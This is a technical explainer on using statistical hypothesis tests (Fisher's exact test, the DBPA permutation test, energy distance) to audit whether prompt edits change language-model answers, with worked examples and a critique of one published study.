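# Statistical hypothesis testing for auditing the robustness of language models to input perturbations

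## Why a changed answer does not show that the prompt edit mattered

A robustness audit of a language model checks how the model's answers respond to changes in its input. The auditor edits a prompt, for example by adding a typo or changing a patient's name in a medical question, then sends both versions to the model and compares the replies. A model can give two different replies to the same prompt, so even when the edit should have made no difference, a changed reply does not by itself show that the model failed. Statistical hypothesis tests help the auditor judge whether two sets of answers differ by more than this ordinary variation would produce.

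### One prompt, many possible answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it knows, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this as a weighted random choice, controlled by a setting called temperature. The higher the temperature, the more often less likely tokens are drawn. Two related settings, top-p and top-k, exclude unlikely tokens from the draw. Each token also affects the probabilities of all the tokens after it, so one unusual draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

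At fixed settings, every possible answer to a prompt has some probability. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, call this set of probabilities the output distribution. An auditor can't write out the full distribution for free text, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, and can only sample from it. Each answer is one draw. Several answers to the same prompt at the same settings are replicates, and the variation among them is sampling noise.

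If a model answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time, two independent answers to the same prompt will disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An auditor who asks once before an edit and once after it will therefore record a change 18% of the time even if the edit has no effect. The auditor can also miss a real effect. If an edit cuts the probability of "yes" from 90% to 65%, one answer from each prompt will still agree 62% of the time.

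Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token, usually reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 engineering essay from Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation mainly to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs for the small model gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. With perturbed inputs, the figures rose to 57% and 27%. The edits evidently added variation, but an auditor who saw only the second pair of figures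 would have attributed all the variation to the edits.

Some leading models do not allow a temperature of zero. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, requests to GPT-6 Astra must leave out temperature and top-p. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives the same instruction for those two models. For the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, the Amazon Web Services page *Claude Fable 5.1* says the temperature "must be 1.0 or unset". Auditors of these models therefore have to accept the randomness and measure it.

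### Edits that should matter and edits that should not

A perturbation is any deliberate edit to the prompt. Auditors introduce typos, change punctuation, paraphrase without changing the meaning, and add irrelevant context, such as a sentence about the weather in a legal question. They also add personas ("Act as a doctor") and change demographic details such as a person's sex, age or name.

Whether a changed answer is a problem depends on the edit. Rauba and colleagues tested models on advice about cardiovascular disease, and separated control edits, which should leave the advice unchanged, from target edits, which should change it. Changing the patient's name is a control edit, while changing a cholesterol reading enough to move the patient into another risk group is a target edit. An audit needs both kinds, since a model that ignored all the patient's details would pass every control. Some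 edits are hard to classify. Age is relevant to heart disease but not to a parking fine, and it is unclear how much a "comedian" persona should alter medical advice. The auditor has to settle such cases using knowledge of the subject, preferably before seeing any answers. The statistics are the same for both kinds of edit, and can only help establish whether the answers changed.

### Eighteen yes before, thirteen after

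Suppose an auditor is checking a medical AI assistant. The original prompt describes a patient and asks whether she should see a doctor today, yes or no. The perturbed prompt contains the same facts with three spelling mistakes. The auditor sends each version 20 times, each time in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The original prompt gets 18 yes and 2 no, and the perturbed prompt gets 13 yes and 7 no. Twenty calls per prompt is realistic. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), which audited six models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, used 15.

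To find out how often chance alone would produce a fall from 90% to 65%, the auditor first needs a precise statement of "no change", called the null hypothesis. Here, the null hypothesis is that the two prompts have the same output distribution, or, for a yes/no question, the same probability of "yes". This is a claim about the model's underlying probabilities, so it can be true even though the 40 observed answers differ between the prompts.

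If the null hypothesis is true, the answers labeled "original" and "perturbed" come from the same source. The auditor can therefore write the 40 answers (31 yes, 9 no) on cards, shuffle them, deal two piles of 20, and record the difference in the number of yes answers between the piles. This difference is the test statistic, a single number that measures how far apart the two sets of answers are. Repeating the shuffle thousands of times shows how large the difference tends to be when the labels are arbitrary. This is a permutation test, and it is valid as long as the answers are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, which is called exchangeability.

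With yes/no answers there is no need to shuffle, because counting gives the exact result. All that matters is how the 9 noes divide between the piles. The share of deals that put k of them in the "original" pile is C(20, k) × C(20, 9 − k) / C(40, 9), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding both directions together gives:

| Noes in the two piles | Gap in the share of yes | Share of all deals |
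|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 5 points | 54.9% |
| 3 and 6 | 15 points | 32.3% |
| 2 and 7 (observed) | 25 points | 10.8% |
| 1 and 8 | 35 points | 1.8% |
| 0 and 9 | 45 points | 0.1% |

A gap of 25 points or more occurs in 10.8 + 1.8 + 0.1 = 12.7% of deals. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and 0.127 is its p-value, which is two-sided because it includes both rises and falls. *Testing for LLM response differences* (Acharyya, Priebe and Helm, 2025) applies the same test to repeated yes/no answers from a Llama model.

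A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, insist that the definition also require every other assumption behind the calculation to hold. This matters in an audit because if the provider updated the model between the two batches without notice, a tiny p-value could be correct but have nothing to do with spelling.

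By convention, a result is statistically significant when p is at most 0.05, so the fall from 90% to 65%, with p = 0.13, is not significant. The original prompt produced 18 yes answers, so the perturbed prompt would have had to produce 11 or fewer for the difference to be significant. At 11, p is 0.03, and at 12 it is 0.06.

### Two ways for the test to go wrong

The false alarm rate, or Type I error rate, is the probability that a test rejects a true null hypothesis. Acharyya and colleagues follow the usual terminology and call a test valid if this rate never exceeds the chosen level. With a cut-off of 0.05, at most 5% of the harmless edits an auditor tests should come out significant in the long run. Fisher's test is stricter than it needs to be on small samples. With 9 noes among 40 answers, only the last two rows of the table would lead to rejection, so the actual false alarm rate is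 about 2%.

A test can also fail to reject when the change is real. The test's power is the probability that it rejects when there is a real change of a given size. If the true probabilities of "yes" were 90% and 65%, Fisher's test at the 0.05 level, with two batches of 20, would detect the difference about 36% of the time. Power should be calculated when planning the test. Greenland and colleagues point out that power calculated afterwards from the observed data is just the p-value in another form and adds no evidence.

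### How large the change might be

The effect size measures how big a change is, not how certain we can be that there is one. In the example, the simplest measure is the difference in the share of yes answers, which is 25 percentage points. A confidence interval gives a range around that estimate. Roughly, a 95% interval contains all the possible true differences that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. The 95% is the share of such intervals that would contain the true value over many audits, if the method's assumptions hold.

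The textbook interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/20 + 0.65 × 0.35/20) ≈ 0.126, so the interval for the fall runs from 0.3 to 49.7 points. That just excludes zero, which would make the result significant after all. But dividing by 19 instead of 20 under the root, which is equally standard, gives an interval from −0.3 to 50.3 points. This includes zero, so the result is no longer significant.

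A verdict that depends on such a detail is not worth much, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain why it happens in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent draws follow a bell curve. With few draws, the approximation is poor and the intervals are usually too narrow. In their simulations of a single model's accuracy, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 data points. If all the answers are the same, the interval has zero width, which would wrongly imply that a model that answered yes 20 times in a row could never answer no. Bowyer and colleagues recommend an older formula, the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian one. Combining the Wilson intervals for the two prompts using Robert Newcombe's method gives a range from about −1 to 48 points.

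This is more useful to an auditor than "not significant". The answers are compatible both with spelling mistakes having no effect and with them eliminating nearly half of the recommendations to see a doctor.

### What the p-value of 0.13 does not mean

A p-value of 0.13 does not mean that there is a 13% chance that the model is robust to these typos, or an 87% chance that it isn't. The calculation assumes that the edit had no effect, so it can't also give the probability of that assumption. That probability depends on how common real effects are among the edits tested, which the p-value does not measure. If 100 of 1,000 edits truly matter, a test with a 5% false alarm rate and 36% power will flag, on average, 36 of the edits that matter and 45 of the 900 that don't, so more than half of the significant results are false alarms. If 500 of the edits mattered, only 25 of the 205 significant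 results would be false alarms.

Even well-trained people misinterpret p-values. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of research methods. Misunderstandings were common in every group. A common one was reading the p-value as the probability of a hypothesis.

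The p-value also does not measure the size of the change. If the same rates of 90% and 65% came from 200 answers per prompt, the p-value would be below one in a million, but the effect size would be the same. With enough answers, even a modest shift becomes significant. Acharyya and colleagues asked the Llama model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two versions of the question whose differences would not matter to a reader. The rates of "yes" were 87.0% and 94.8%, and with 168,700 answers to each version, the p-value was practically zero. The American Statistical Association issued six principles in 2016, which EpiMonitor's *Growing Concern About Statistical Errors Triggers Statement* prints in full. One of them is that a p-value "does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result".

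An auditor's most likely mistake is to report p = 0.13 as a pass. Greenland and colleagues stress that when p is above 0.05, the null hypothesis is one of many hypotheses that fit the data. In the example, a fall of 25 points fits the data better than no fall.

### Which question the auditor is asking

"Did the edit matter?" can mean several things, and each calls for a different comparison:

- Is there any change in the output distribution? This is the null hypothesis of the example. For free text it covers differences in content, length and tone as well as in the final verdict.
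- Has the average score changed? On a yes/no question this amounts to the same thing, because the probability of "yes" fixes the whole distribution. On a ten-point scale it does not: a model that always answers 5 and a model that answers 1 or 9 with equal probability have the same average.
- Did the edit cause more change than a harmless paraphrase would? *Compared to What?* (2026) treats sampling noise as the weaker of two yardsticks, and reports edits to medical prompts whose effects exceeded it and yet were indistinguishable from those of rewording.
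- Is the change larger than a tolerance set in advance? If the medical assistant's owner can accept a shift of up to 10 points, an interval from −1 to 48 leaves the matter open, and the auditor needs more answers.

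## Distribution-based perturbation analysis: a permutation test on the similarity of answers

Fisher's test works on yes/no answers because the auditor can count them. If the medical assistant writes paragraphs instead, 20 replies to one prompt will probably be 20 different texts, so the auditor has nothing to count. Different texts can also mean the same thing. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, a model may produce "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" with different probabilities, although the advice is identical. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis (DBPA), keeps the null hypothesis of the yes/no example, that the two prompts have the same output distribution, but uses a test statistic that measures how similar the answers are in meaning.

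### From paragraphs to a p-value

The auditor only needs to send prompts and read the replies, so the method also works on models whose internals are secret. It has six steps:

1. Draw k answers from the original prompt and k from the perturbed prompt, all independently.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding. This is a vector, or list of numbers, which a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions.
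3. Measure the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, a·b / (|a| |b|). It is 1 when the directions coincide. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25 = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the formula is the same.
4. Collect two sets of similarities. P0 contains one value for every pair of original answers, which makes k(k − 1)/2 values. P1 pairs every original answer with every perturbed answer, which makes k² values.
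5. Compute the test statistic ω, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P0 and P1.
6. Pool the 2k answers, deal them at random into two piles of k, and compute ω again as if the first pile were the original answers. Repeat this B times and count how often the reshuffled ω is at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is (1 + count) / (1 + B).

If the edit has no effect, an original answer should resemble a perturbed answer about as much as it resembles another original answer, so P0 and P1 should look alike. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart they are. With M as the average of the two distributions,

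ω = ½ Σ P0 log₂(P0/M) + ½ Σ P1 log₂(P1/M),

where the sums run over the possible similarity values. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Rauba and colleagues chose this measure because it is symmetric and bounded, and because it responds to changes in a distribution's shape as well as its location.

The 1 added to the count in step 6 accounts for the real arrangement, which is itself one of the possible arrangements, and it keeps the p-value above zero. An auditor could ask the model for thousands of new answers instead of reshuffling, but model calls are usually the main expense, and reshuffling reuses answers the auditor already has.

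### A worked case with four answers per prompt

Suppose all four answers to the original prompt advise the patient to see a doctor today, while one of the four answers to the misspelled prompt gives the same advice and the other three advise waiting. Suppose also that any two answers with the same advice have a similarity of about 0.9, and any two with different advice have a similarity of about 0.6, so we can call each similarity high or low.

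P0 then contains 6 pairs, all high. P1 contains 16 pairs, 4 high and 12 low. The average distribution M is 62.5% high and 37.5% low, which gives

ω = ½ × log₂(1/0.625) + ½ × [0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.625) + 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.375)] ≈ 0.55.

There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to deal eight answers into two piles of four. The value of ω depends only on how many of the three "wait" answers land in the pile labeled "original":

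| "Wait" answers in the "original" pile | Number of deals | High similarities in P0 | High similarities in P1 | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (observed) | 5 | 100% | 25% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 2 | 30 | 33% | 50% | 0.02 |
| 3 | 5 | 50% | 25% | 0.05 |

No deal gives a larger ω than the observed one, but 5 of the 70 equal it, so the exact p-value is 5/70 = 0.07. An auditor who used 999 random deals would typically find about 71 that equal it, for a p-value of about 72/1,000. If all four perturbed answers had advised waiting, only 2 of the 70 deals would match the observed ω, and p would be 0.03. With three answers per prompt, the same perfect split gives 2 matching deals out of 20 and a p-value of 0.10, which is not significant.

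The result depends on which prompt is labeled the original. The last row of the table divides the answers the same way but swaps the labels, and ω falls from 0.55 to 0.05 because P0 uses only pairs from the "original" pile. If the mixed answers had come from the original prompt and the unanimous ones from the perturbed prompt, p would have been 10/70 = 0.14. It is usually obvious which prompt is the original, but when the auditor is comparing two patients' names, they should choose one as the original before seeing the data.

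### Shuffling answers, not similarities

The 22 similarities in the worked case come from only eight answers, so each answer contributes to several of them. If the auditor ignored this and shuffled the similarities directly, all six values in P0 would be high in only 210 of the 74,613 possible assignments. The p-value would then be 0.003, about 25 times too small.

Rauba and colleagues therefore assume exchangeability only for the raw answers. They point out that shuffling the similarities would not guarantee exchangeability, because the similarities are correlated. In an earlier preprint on the method, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), the same three researchers assumed exchangeability "in the similarity space".

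### Eight personas, nine models

In their main case study, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, then asked it again with an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front. They expected four medical personas to leave the answers unchanged and four others to change them: a comedian, a robot from the future, a child and a reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They used OpenAI's ada-002 model for the embeddings. The table gives ω for each combination of model and persona, with values in bold where p was below 0.05.

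| Model | Doctor | Nurse | Medical practitioner | Medical supervisor | Comedian | Robot | Reviewer | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | **0.32** | 0.15 | **0.28** | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.24 | **0.26** | **0.28** | **0.33** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | **0.36** | **0.31** | **0.30** | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 | 0.20 | **0.30** | **0.33** | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.17 | **0.27** |
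| Gemma-2-9B | **0.41** | **0.24** | **0.30** | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SmolLM-135M | 0.14 | 0.13 | **0.29** | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.13 | **0.28** |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| MagicPrompt | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B | **0.31** | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 | **0.37** |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are out of date, but the study is still a useful example of how to read such a table.

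Rauba and colleagues conclude that the two large models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, behave as expected, and that smaller models are less robust because they show "no such relationship" between persona and change. The first conclusion is roughly right, since neither large model reacts significantly to a medical persona, while GPT-4 reacts to two of the four others and GPT-3.5 to three.

The claim about small models does not fit Llama-3.1-8B. Its answers change significantly for three of the four non-medical personas and none of the medical ones, which matches the expected pattern as well as GPT-3.5's results do and better than GPT-4's. The other six small models lack the pattern, with a combined seven significant results in 24 medical tests and three in 24 non-medical tests. Three of the seven come from Gemma-2-9B, which has no significant non-medical results. But with 72 tests in the table, three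 or four would be significant by chance even if no persona had any effect, so any single result is weak evidence.

Phi-3-mini and MagicPrompt have no significant results, which makes them as robust as GPT-4 by the researchers' standard for medical personas. The table does not show whether the personas had no effect on their answers or the answers varied so much that the test had little power to detect a change.

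The test depends heavily on k, the number of answers drawn, but the researchers leave k for each auditor to choose and do not report the value they used. They also do not report B, the number of reshuffles, or the temperature. For the comedian persona, GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-8B have p-values below 0.001. The formula cannot give a value below 1/(1 + B), so B must have been at least 1,000. An appendix on costs assumes 200 tokens per perturbation but budgets for 2,000, which might mean ten answers or might be a slip. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025), a companion paper on the effect of single words, used a temperature of 1 and printed code that draws 40 answers per prompt and reshuffles them 500 times. The persona study can't have used exactly those settings, since 500 reshuffles are too few for its smallest p-values.

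### How large is a divergence of 0.2?

Rauba and colleagues treat ω as an effect size, but the seemingly moderate 0.22 for GPT-4 as a doctor may reflect no change at all. The divergence can't be negative, so random differences between P0 and P1 always push it up instead of cancelling out. In the worked case, ω averages 0.05 over all 70 deals, even though the labels in those deals are arbitrary. This average is the noise floor, the value to expect from sampling noise alone.

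The floor in the persona study was evidently much higher. All 54 non-significant values lie between 0.12 and 0.28, and the 18 significant ones between 0.24 and 0.41. The ranges overlap, so 0.24 is significant for Gemma-2-9B as a nurse but not for GPT-3.5 as a comedian. An auditor could correct for this by reporting the observed ω next to the average of the reshuffled values, which step 6 already produces. This would show how much of the observed ω is noise.

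A second problem is that the divergence needs bins. Two different pairs of answers will almost never have exactly the same cosine similarity. If the auditor treated every distinct value as its own category, P0 and P1 would have no categories in common, ω would be 1 for the real labels and for every reshuffle, and the p-value would always be 1. The worked case avoided this by sorting similarities into high and low. In a real audit, the auditor has to divide the scale into intervals or fit smooth curves to the values. Very wide intervals hide real differences, and very narrow ones push ω toward 1.

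Rauba and colleagues write only that they turn each set of similarities into "an empirical probability measure". Their values are well below the maximum, so they must have grouped or smoothed the similarities, but without the details readers can't interpret a value of 0.22 or compare it with one from another audit. They also call ω both a divergence and a "JSD distance". The distance is usually defined as the square root of the divergence, so if ω is the distance, a reported 0.2 would be a divergence of 0.04.

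The p-value is safer because the test remains valid as long as the auditor applies the same binning rule to the real labels and to every reshuffle, though a poor choice of bins can reduce its power. The companion paper avoids binning by using the energy distance, which averages the distances between answers directly. Rauba and colleagues say they chose it partly because it requires no "intermediate density estimation".

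The findings also depend on the choice of statistic and embedding. The researchers repeated the persona experiment on GPT-3.5's answers with three other embedding models, Jasper, Stella and Kalm. All eight personas were significant with each embedding, including the four medical ones. The ω values for the medical personas were between 0.02 and 0.09, whereas values of 0.17 to 0.21 had not been significant with ada-002. Such a large drop in the noise floor suggests that the number of answers or the binning changed along with the embedding. Replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the energy distance, for the same eight personas, also made all the medical ones significant.

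So "Act as a doctor" probably did change the answers a little, and the main experiment failed to detect it. The difference in effect size was more consistent. With the three alternative embeddings, the child persona scored between 0.35 and 0.48, several times as much as any medical persona. The robot persona scored 0.04 or 0.05, no different from the medical group.

Rauba and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They find that p-values and effect sizes are generally sensitive to the embedding, though they regard verdicts on significance as fairly consistent across distance measures. They describe the paper as conceptual and call for stronger empirical evidence, tests in other domains and clearer guidelines for choosing distances and embeddings. They add that a non-significant result means only that the test detected no shift under the chosen similarity function. They also note that turning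 audit findings into a more robust model remains a challenge.

### Scoring models on cardiovascular advice

The persona study tested whether one edit changed the answers. In their second case study, Rauba and colleagues tried to score a model's overall ability to react to the right edits. They wrote patient descriptions and asked the model for recommendations under the guidelines of NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. One patient, John, is a 70-year-old smoker with a total cholesterol of 6.7 mmol/L, no diabetes and a family history of heart disease. They then applied control edits, such as a new name, and target edits, such as a changed cholesterol reading, and computed a p-value for each.

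At a given cut-off α, the false-positive rate is the share of control edits with a p-value below α, and the true-positive rate is the same share for target edits. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as α moves from 0 to 1 gives a curve. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen target edit has a smaller p-value than a randomly chosen control edit, with ties counting as half. A model that reacted equally to both kinds of edit would have an AUC of 0.5.

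On their conference poster, Rauba and colleagues report an AUC of 0.65 for Mistral-7B, 0.56 for Phi-3-mini and 0.43 for MagicPrompt. They also show that the best model depends on the false positive rate the user accepts. Phi-3-mini detects the most target edits at a 1% rate (5% of them), and Mistral-7B detects the most at a 5% rate (23%).

Some of the other results are hard to believe as a ranking of how well models tell a relevant cholesterol reading from an irrelevant name. At a false-positive rate of 20%, SmolLM-135M, which has only 135 million parameters, has a true-positive rate of 43%. GPT-3.5 has a true-positive rate of 17%, below the 20% expected by chance, and it does no better than chance at any of the five false-positive levels on the poster.

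A likely reason is that the AUC depends on the power of the test as well as on the model. If GPT-3.5 mentioned statins more often after a rise in cholesterol but gave the same advice on diet, exercise and smoking, the similarity of whole answers would hardly change. Drawing more answers would make this difference easier to detect and raise the AUC, even though the model's behavior would be the same.

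The AUC can depend heavily on how many answers the auditor draws per prompt. Suppose control edits have no effect, the test statistic follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and target edits raise its mean by 0.5 when the auditor draws 10 answers per prompt. The AUC is then 0.64. Quadrupling the number of answers doubles the shift, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the AUC rises to 0.76 with 40 answers and 0.92 with 160. Even with the same number of answers for every model, the comparison isn't fair, because the test has less power on a model whose answers vary more.

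Sampling more answers does not always improve the AUC. If a new name has even a tiny real effect, a large enough sample will give both control and target edits the smallest possible p-value, 1/(1 + B), and these ties will move the AUC back toward 0.5.

A "false positive" on a control edit, such as a change of name, may be a false alarm by the test, or the test may have correctly detected that the model gives different advice to patients with different names. An auditor can distinguish the two to some extent by fixing α at 0.05. If the control edits have no effect, about 5% of them at most should be significant, so a rate of 20% across many control edits would be evidence that the model responds to them. The AUC doesn't show this rate, because it depends only on how the p-values of controls and targets rank against each other.

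A true positive shows only that the advice changed, so a model that recommended less treatment in response to higher cholesterol would still be counted as correct. Rauba and colleagues say that an AUC has no meaningful interpretation on its own and recommend using it only to compare models or systems, but differences in statistical power affect those comparisons too.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

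The same test can compare two models on one prompt. In the third case study, Rauba and colleagues took GPT-4 as the reference, collected answers to the same questions from eight other models, and ran the test as if a change of model were an edit. A company could use such a test to check whether a cheaper or updated model will answer its customers differently.

Only Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM-135M differed significantly from GPT-4, both with p = 0.02. The p-value was 0.10 for GPT-2, 0.24 for GPT-3.5, 0.28 for Phi-3-mini, 0.37 for MagicPrompt, 0.50 for Mistral-7B and 0.67 for Gemma-2-9B. These are averages over five runs. The 2024 preprint, which has the same figures, also shows how much the runs differed. For GPT-3.5, the standard deviation was 0.25, slightly larger than the average. An average of p-values is not itself a p-value, so comparing it with 0.05 does not guarantee a 5% false alarm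 rate.

Rauba and colleagues summarize the result as "Most models align; some small LMs differ". This summary treats a non-significant result as evidence of sameness, the same mistake as reporting p = 0.13 as a pass. MagicPrompt is a small model built to write prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. Anyone who read a few of their answers to a medical question could tell them from GPT-4's. If the test did not detect a difference, it either had too few answers or used a statistic that does not capture how the answers differ.

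## What different test statistics can and cannot detect

When a test fails to distinguish GPT-2's medical advice from GPT-4's, drawing more answers may solve the problem, but only if the test statistic is sensitive to the way the answers differ. A test is consistent if its power tends to 1 as the number of answers grows, whatever the difference between the two output distributions. Fisher's test is consistent for yes/no answers. If the share of yes answers falls from 90% to 65%, its power is 36% with 20 answers per prompt and over 99% with 200. DBPA is not consistent, because it can miss some very large changes no matter how many answers the auditor draws.

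### Answers spread around a circle

Suppose the embeddings of a model's answers all lie on a circle. The original prompt produces answers spread evenly around it, while the perturbed prompt always produces the same answer, at a single point.

DBPA compares P0, the similarities between pairs of original answers, with P1, the similarities between original and perturbed answers. If the original answers are spread evenly around a circle, the angle from any fixed point on the circle to a random original answer is equally likely to take any value. This holds whether the fixed point is another original answer or a perturbed one, so P0 and P1 have the same distribution and the divergence between them is zero.

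If the auditor swaps the two prompts and treats the unanimous answers as the original ones, every similarity in P0 is 1, while P1 ranges from −1 to 1. The divergence is now large, although the two sets of answers have not changed.

The same problem arises with a yes/no question. Suppose the model says "yes" half the time before an edit and every time after it, and we count two answers as similar when they agree. Two original answers agree half the time, and so do an original answer and a perturbed one. The same is true for any new rate q of "yes", because the chance of agreement is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5. Comparing P0 with P1 therefore can't detect any change when the original answers are evenly split.

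Fisher's test detects this change, giving p = 0.0004 for 10 yes answers out of 20 before the edit and 20 out of 20 after it. DBPA's permutation test will still reject in some samples, because the original answers rarely split exactly evenly, but its power levels off at about 21% however many answers the auditor draws. If the prompts are swapped, ω approaches 0.31 and the power approaches 1 as the number of answers grows.

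### The similarities that DBPA leaves out

In both examples, the edit changed how similar the perturbed answers are to one another, which DBPA does not measure. *Reducing multidimensional two-sample data to one-dimensional interpoint comparisons* (Maa, Pearl and Bartoszyński, 1996) proves that the distributions underlying two groups are equal if and only if the distances within the first group, within the second group and between the groups all have the same distribution. A complete comparison therefore needs all three sets of distances.

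The proof is short when the possible answers form a list, as a language model's do. Let p(y) and q(y) be the probabilities of answer y under the original and perturbed prompts, and use a distance that is zero only when two answers are identical. Two original answers are identical with probability Σp², two perturbed answers with probability Σq², and one of each with probability Σpq. If the three sets of distances have the same distribution, these three probabilities must be equal, so

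Σp² + Σq² − 2Σpq = 0.

The left side equals Σ(p − q)², which is zero only if p(y) = q(y) for every answer. In the yes/no example, the three probabilities are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the left side is 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. DBPA compares only the first and third probabilities, which are equal.

Betken, Marjanovic and Proksch (2025), in *Extending Characterizations of Multivariate Laws via Distance Distributions*, use the same idea for continuous data, replacing identical answers with answers within a tiny radius of each other. For such data, the 1996 theorem requires a distance that scales with the points and depends only on the difference between them. Cosine distance does not meet these requirements, but Betken and colleagues extend the theorem to surfaces such as a sphere, where distance is measured along the surface. This covers embeddings scaled to length 1, whose cosine similarity depends only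 on the angle between them. The theorem holds in general for discrete data, according to the review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023).

An auditor can therefore fix DBPA without new model calls by also computing the similarities within the perturbed group. Betken and colleagues cite several tests based on distances within and between samples, including one by Montero-Manso and Vilar that compares the full distributions. With a test that treats both groups alike, the auditor also doesn't have to decide which prompt counts as the original, but such a test still can't distinguish two texts that have the same embedding.

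### Energy distance depends on the distance inside it

The energy distance combines all three sets of distances, but uses only their averages. If X and X′ are independent original answers, Y and Y′ are independent perturbed answers, and E denotes an average over the output distributions, it is

2E d(X, Y) − E d(X, X′) − E d(Y, Y′).

The energy distance between two distributions of embeddings, computed with Euclidean distance, is zero only if the distributions are the same. With enough samples, a permutation test based on it will therefore almost certainly detect any fixed difference between them.

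Cosine distance gives a much weaker guarantee. Let u and v be two embeddings scaled to length 1, so that their cosine distance is 1 − u·v. Write μ for the mean of the scaled original embeddings and ν for the mean of the perturbed ones. Because the answers are independent, the average of a dot product is the dot product of the averages:

- E d(X, Y) = 1 − μ·ν
- E d(X, X′) = 1 − |μ|²
- E d(Y, Y′) = 1 − |ν|²

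The energy distance is then 2 − 2μ·ν − 1 + |μ|² − 1 + |ν|² = |μ − ν|². This is the squared distance between the two mean embeddings, so the test cannot detect any change that does not move the mean.

The cosine energy distance can miss a change in which recommendations appear together. Suppose a model advises a patient with high cholesterol. Under the original prompt, half the answers recommend a statin and a follow-up blood test, and half recommend neither. Under the perturbed prompt, half recommend only the statin, and half recommend only the follow-up test. Suppose also that each answer's embedding has three coordinates: ±0.48 for statin or no statin, ±0.36 for follow-up or no follow-up, and 0.8 for the shared topic. Each vector has length 1, and the mean under both prompts is (0, 0, 0.8). The cosine energy distance is therefore zero, even though every answer that recommends a statin now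 omits the follow-up test.

The energy distance detects the change when it is computed with Euclidean distance. Two answers to the same prompt are either identical or 1.2 apart, averaging 0.6. An original and a perturbed answer are either 0.96 or 0.72 apart, averaging 0.84. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 0.84 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.48. DBPA would also detect this change, since the similarities are 1 or 0.28 within the original group and 0.54 or 0.74 between the groups. So DBPA can detect a change that the cosine energy distance misses, and the circle example shows that the reverse can also happen.

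In their companion paper on single words, Rauba and colleagues replace each word of a prompt with near-synonyms suggested by GPT-4 and use the energy distance to measure how much the answers change. They wanted a distance that would "capture different moments of the distribution", meaning its spread and shape as well as its average. But their code and their list of settings both specify cosine distance, so their scores capture only the shift in the mean embedding. They report that Euclidean distance gave similar results, so using it would have changed little in their results and made the test consistent. The formula in the main text has similarities where distances belong, which reverses the sign, so anyone reimplementing the method should follow the code.

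A test with a blind spot can still be the more powerful one on a particular audit. In the persona comparison mentioned earlier, Rauba and colleagues found the Jensen–Shannon divergence significant only for the reviewer and the child, while the cosine and Euclidean energy distances were both significant for all eight personas. The cosine energy distance was 0.01 for each medical persona and 0.14 for the child. The square roots of these values show how far the mean embedding moved, about 0.1 for the medical personas and 0.37 for the child. The energy distance was probably more sensitive here because it avoids bins.

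### Maximum mean discrepancy and string kernels

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) generalizes this approach. It starts from a kernel k, a function that scores the similarity of two answers by comparing some set of their features, and computes

E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y).

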